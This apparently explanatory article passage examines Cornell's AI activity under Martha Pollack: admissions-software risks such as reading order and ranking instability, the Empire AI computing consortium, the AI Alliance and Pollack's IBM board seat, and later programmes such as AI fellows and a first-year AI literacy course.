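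As worded, Pollack's remark and the administration report are consistent, since both leave the decision to people. The panel's rule is stricter because it also excludes predictions and recommendations. Coverage of the administration report does not mention that limit, and "supplement" is vague enough to include a score on every file.

A tool can also affect who gets in by setting the order in which applications are read, without scoring or rejecting anyone. Lee, Harvey and colleagues (2024), most of them at Cornell, used four years of data from an unnamed selective US university in *Algorithms for College Admissions Decision Support*. After talking to the university's admissions staff, they modelled officers as filling places while working through the pile. If 1,000 equally good applicants competed for 600 places under that system, the last 400 to be read would have no chance, however fair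 their readers were, because the reading order would determine who got in.

Sorting applications is not new. *Evaluating a Learned Admission-Prediction Model as a Replacement for Standardized Tests* (Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims, 2023) describes a selective university, also unnamed, that used test scores to divide applicants into three pools and read the top pool first. In 2019–20 that pool held 56.6 per cent of applicants and produced 83.1 per cent of those admitted. Its applicants were therefore nearly four times as likely to get in as those in the other two pools ((83.1 ÷ 56.6) ÷ (16.9 ÷ 43.4) ≈ 3.8).

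Reading order did not cause all of that difference, since high scores also impress readers. Officers read every application and clearly looked beyond the scores. Only 8.8 per cent of the top pool came from underrepresented minorities, compared with 30 per cent of the admitted class.

Lee, Kizilcec and Joachims trained a model on past decisions to predict each applicant's chance of admission, and proposed sorting the pool by its predictions instead of test scores. The model was better than test scores at identifying the students the university admitted, and its top group was closer to the admitted class in demographic make-up. The researchers wanted it to organise the reading, not to produce a shortlist. Kizilcec and Joachims work at Cornell, yet their method appears to be what Pollack's panel ruled out two months later, because it sorts applicants by a predicted decision. The panel's advice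 to use software to help staff prioritise their time is safe only if the software sorts by something else, such as which files are complete.

Such rankings can also be unstable. When Lee, Harvey and colleagues repeatedly trained the same kind of model on random resamples of the same records, at most 9 per cent of applicants were always in the top 20 per cent. A perfectly stable ranking would have kept the full 20 per cent there. For many applicants near the top, whether they were read early would have depended partly on chance.

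Training a model on past admissions decisions also raises a legal problem. In June 2023, the US Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions, and The Cornell Review warned that a model trained on earlier decisions could carry the old preferences forward. According to BestColleges' *Cornell Eyes New Admissions Strategies Following SCOTUS Decision*, Pollack's panel recognised a broader danger, that such models favour the kinds of students who have done well at Cornell before, and called for regular recalibration. Removing race from the data may satisfy the legal requirement, but it changes which applications are read first. Lee, Harvey and colleagues found that it made the top-ranked group less diverse without meaningfully improving its academic merit.

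Software meant to supplement human review can still strongly influence decisions, as it did at the University of Texas at Austin. The university used a program called GRADE to score applicants for graduate study. Reviewers were supposed to confirm the very high and very low scores quickly and spend most of their time on the uncertain cases. People made the final decisions, but in practice an applicant with a very low score depended on a hurried reviewer disagreeing with the software. The university abandoned GRADE in 2020, after years of use, because of concerns that it reinforced historical bias.

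Fortune (2025) reported that Stony Brook University in New York is testing AI that summarises essays and recommendation letters and highlights what an officer should consider, such as an illness that might explain a bad year. The summaries do no harm if officers also read the whole file, and may help them notice more, but officers who read only the summary won't know what it left out. Georgia Tech is testing a tool to find students who don't realise they qualify for federal grants. This is much easier to defend, because a mistake need not deprive anyone of a place.

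Using software in admissions is acceptable as long as a person reads each full application before the places are filled. Software can check transcripts or estimate aid without interfering with that reading. If it ranks applicants or replaces their essays with summaries, some applications may not be read in full in time, even if an employee signs every decision.

It is unclear whether Cornell uses AI to review applications. In October 2023, Higher Ed Dive reported that the university had added an essay question the panel recommended, but a spokesperson would not say which other proposals it would adopt. BestColleges' summary states that Cornell "uses AI tools in admissions", but the article itself describes only recommendations. No coverage since then shows Cornell using AI to review applications or rules it out. Cornell's colleges control their own admissions, so one could start before the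 others. If any of them does, the administrative task force's advice would require Cornell to tell applicants.

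## Which AI programmes did Cornell and Cornell Tech pursue under Pollack?

Cornell was starting AI programmes well before ChatGPT. In December 2018, during Pollack's second year as president, the university announced the Cornell-r4 Applied AI Initiative with r4 Technologies, an AI company created by the founders of the travel site Priceline. Teams of master's students would work on real problems for r4 and other companies, according to Campus Technology's *Cornell Launches Applied AI Initiative* (2018). The partners also planned required undergraduate courses in data science and AI.

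The university-wide Cornell AI Initiative followed in late 2021. The Cornell Daily Sun described its purpose as promoting research and opportunities in AI. One reason to run such a programme across a university is that people who understand AI and people who could use it often work in different colleges. For example, a plant scientist with 50,000 photographs of diseased leaves may need a computer scientist's help to train a model to recognise the disease, while the computer scientist may not know which spots on a leaf matter.

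It is hard to say how much the initiative achieved under Pollack, because no one can check whether it met a goal like promoting research, and Cornell's computer scientists would have published papers on AI without it. But the university still runs new AI programmes under the initiative's name.

### Cornell Tech and "the AI era"

Greg Morrisett, the dean of Cornell Tech, framed the campus's mission around "the AI era" in a September 2023 presentation. He wanted Cornell Tech to lead in translational AI, which means turning AI research into tools that work outside the laboratory.

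One example is Cornell's collaboration on heart disease with NewYork-Presbyterian, a large hospital system in New York City. It was to run for three years and cost $15 million. If the researchers wanted a model that spots early heart failure in electrocardiograms, the routine recordings of the heart's electrical activity, they would first train it on old recordings from patients whose later health the hospital knows. They would then test it on new patients, preferably at another hospital, because the model may have learned a quirk of one hospital's machines instead of a sign of disease.

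If the model passes, its warnings have to reach doctors early enough for treatment to help, with few enough false alarms that doctors don't start ignoring them. Showing that the tool improves health then requires comparing patients treated with and without it. A model can do well on old recordings and still fail at any of these later steps, which are the point of translational work. The partners' plan to spend $15 million is not evidence that any patient has benefited.

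Morrisett's presentation also included new degrees, but these were still only plans, and Pollack left nine months later. Break Through Tech's AI programme was further along. Break Through Tech is based at Cornell Tech and helps women and other underrepresented students enter technology careers. Its AI programme teaches undergraduates machine learning and has them work on projects from companies. A better measure of the programme than enrolment would be how many students find technical jobs they would not otherwise have got.

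Pollack told The Cornell Daily Sun in May 2023 that $500 million of the university's $5 billion fundraising target was for Cornell Tech. The money was for the campus as a whole, not only for AI.

### Empire AI

In January 2024, Governor Kathy Hochul of New York announced Empire AI, a consortium of universities that would share a computing centre in upstate New York. The members were Cornell, Columbia, New York University, Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, the State University of New York (SUNY) and the City University of New York (CUNY), according to Castillo (2024) in *6 New York Colleges to Lead New AI Consortium*.

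The project was to cost more than $400 million, with up to $275 million from the state and more than $125 million from the universities and private donors. Cornell and the other three private universities would give $25 million each, according to StateScoop's *New York governor Hochul proposes AI research center*. The donors included the Simons Foundation, which funds mathematics and basic science, and Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg.

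Empire AI was created because academics lack the computing power that companies have. Training a large language model takes many specialised chips working together for weeks. A professor without those chips can still study a company's finished model by sending it questions, but can't retrain it on different data to find out why it behaves as it does. The Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Launches First Phase of Empire AI* (2024) argued that this concentration of computing power was leaving researchers, public interest organisations and small companies behind.

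Pollack said the shared facility would speed up research and responsible AI tools "to the benefit of all New Yorkers". Castillo reported that she also called it "imperative" that universities like Cornell work together to "optimize AI technology in service of the public good".

Researchers could use Empire AI's computers for public benefit or private gain, such as to design a drug for a neglected disease or a product for a professor's start-up. The governor's office listed new start-ups among the project's benefits. Empire AI does change who decides how researchers use the computers. It is a non-profit corporation whose board includes representatives of the state and the universities, including Cornell.

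Morrisett gave a more specific reason in October 2024, saying that academic researchers would explore AI's limitations and the policies needed to make it serve the public. This is a good argument, because a company has little incentive to publish the failures of its own product. A new state centre at Binghamton University will be one test of it. The centre will evaluate powerful AI systems using computing power developed through Empire AI, according to News 12's *New York launches first-in-the-nation AI research institute to test powerful systems* (2026).

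### Where Empire AI stands in 2026

The legislature funded Empire AI in spring 2024, while Pollack was still president, but the first computers started work only after she left. The consortium is building the project in three phases:

- **Alpha** opened at the University at Buffalo in October 2024 with a gift from the Simons Foundation. It has supported more than 130 research projects.
- **Beta**, a $40 million supercomputer, came fully online in August 2026. It has 11 times Alpha's capacity for training AI models and 40 times its capacity for running them. More than 300 projects were waiting to use it.
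- **Gamma** will be the permanent centre, also at Buffalo. Officials broke ground on 19 November 2026.

The date for Gamma appears to have slipped. In August, the Office of Governor Hochul's *Governor Hochul Announces Empire AI Beta Fully Online* (2026) projected that the building would be complete by the end of 2027. Three months later, University at Buffalo's *Breaking ground on Empire AI’s permanent home* (2026) projected that it would be operational in late summer 2028. Some of the gap may be time needed to install and test the computers after the building is finished.

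The project has grown to ten members, and its funding passed $500 million in June 2025, including up to $340 million in state capital, according to CNYBJ, a central New York business journal.

Empire AI's *Who We Are* describes Beta's computing power as typically available only to the largest technology companies. That is an exaggeration, since those companies spend billions of dollars on a single data centre. If the 300 waiting projects shared Beta equally, each would get about $133,000 worth of a machine that will be out of date within a few years. Academics still can't train a model to rival the best commercial ones, but they can train smaller models, adapt published ones, and run experiments far too big for a department's own computers, which is enough for a great deal of useful research.

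Cornell could have spent its $25 million on its own machine, at a little over half the price of Beta. But it would also have had to provide a building, electricity and specialist staff, and pay to replace the machine when its chips aged. Sharing makes more sense for researchers who need a very large machine for two weeks a year, while those who need a modest one every day may be better off with their own. The state's project totals cover all the members, so they don't show how much Cornell's researchers have gained.

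### The AI Alliance and Pollack's seat on IBM's board

A month before the Empire AI announcement, Cornell became a founding member of the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023 to promote open AI. Developers of an open model publish the trained model for anyone to download and run. This suits universities because researchers can run the model on a university computer, so confidential data stays in-house and the version never changes unexpectedly. The main objection is that a developer can't recall a model after publishing it, and users can remove its safeguards.

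The founders also had a commercial interest in openness. Meta had built Llama 2, one of the best-known open models, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which kept their leading models closed, were not among the founding members. Universities could support openness without having that commercial interest, and many joined, including Yale, Dartmouth, New York University and the University of Tokyo.

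Krystyn Van Vliet, Cornell's vice president for research and innovation, said that open innovation "thrives on experimentation and dialogue" and that Cornell looked forward to contributing to the discussions and technologies. The AI Alliance planned working groups on subjects such as safety testing, open models and AI skills, but its launch announcement mentioned no money or staff from Cornell.

Pollack was a director of IBM at the time, elected by its board in December 2018 with effect from 1 February 2019 (IBM, 2018). IBM's *2024 Notice of Annual Meeting and Proxy Statement* (2024) lists Pollack as a member in 2023 of the committee that sets executives' pay. Pollack is still on the board, according to IBM's profile *Martha E. Pollack*, updated in 2026.

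When Pollack joined IBM's board, two Cornell students argued in *Why Martha Pollack's New Position Needs Scrutiny* that the appointment seemed to breach the university's conflict-of-interest policy, which covers anyone able to influence Cornell's decisions for personal gain (DeMassa and Delgado, 2019). They noted that IBM's other directors had each received at least $300,000 in 2017, and asked whether Pollack would be paid the same and what part Cornell's trustees had played in approving the appointment. Pollack's explanation was that universities and companies each benefit from knowing more about the other.

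IBM's board judged Pollack to be independent. Companies check independence to make sure that directors can stand up to managers on behalf of shareholders, whereas Cornell's policy is meant to protect the university. A director can therefore be independent under IBM's rules and still have a conflict of interest at Cornell.

No source shows that Pollack had any part in Cornell's decision to join the Alliance, or that IBM used the seat to influence it. The sources also don't record whether she stepped aside from the decision. Cornell had other reasons to join. DeMassa and Delgado described older links between IBM and Cornell Tech, including a brain-inspired chip in 2014 and a programme for women in technology in 2017.

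### What continued after Pollack left

Cornell now has a vice provost for AI strategy, Thorsten Joachims, a computer scientist who worked on the study of admissions predictions. He and the provost, Kavita Bala, lead the university's AI work. A senior post like this makes one person responsible for spotting duplication, such as when the computing office and a college are about to buy the same tool. The post can't force teachers to agree about AI, but they don't need to agree because Cornell's approach is course by course.

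In May 2026, the university announced an AI fellows programme for its administration, funded by a three-year, $1.25 million gift from longtime donors James and Rebecca Morgan. Cornell plans to recruit six to eight early-career fellows each year, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *Cornell launches AI fellows initiative backed by $1.25 million donor gift*. They will spend one to three years on projects that use AI to improve the university's operations. Ayham Boucher, who helps lead the programme, said fellows would learn "where AI shines and where it fails" in their own areas of work.

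The gift comes to about $417,000 a year, or between $52,000 and $69,000 for each of six to eight fellows if Cornell spends it on nothing else. The programme will probably need other money to last. Its first year includes the launch of a sandbox for staff and students. The administration report had recommended sandboxes more than two years earlier, though Cornell may have offered other protected tools in the meantime.

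Cornell also requires every first-year undergraduate to take an online course on AI at the start of the autumn term. The two-hour course covers how AI works, its ethics, its effects on education and how to write a personal policy for using it, according to The Cornell Daily Sun's *Cornell Launches AI Critical Literacy Program for All First-Year Undergraduate Students* (2026). One of its aims is to help students decide "how and whether to use AI", which is close to the AI literacy Pollack had called for at Dartmouth. Two hours is long enough to explain why chatbots invent sources, but too short to give students much practice at spotting invented ones.

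Cornell Tech researchers are working with Mastercard on better ways to evaluate and audit generative AI, according to Cornell Chronicle's *Cornell Tech Partners With Mastercard to Advance AI Governance Standards*. An audit checks a system against a stated standard. For example, auditors might send the same complaint in fluent and in broken English to a chatbot that answers questions about disputed payments, then compare the advice. Mastercard's AI governance programme supports the research, which gives the researchers practical problems to solve. Because of that support, it is also important that they can publish what they find, including results Mastercard would not like.
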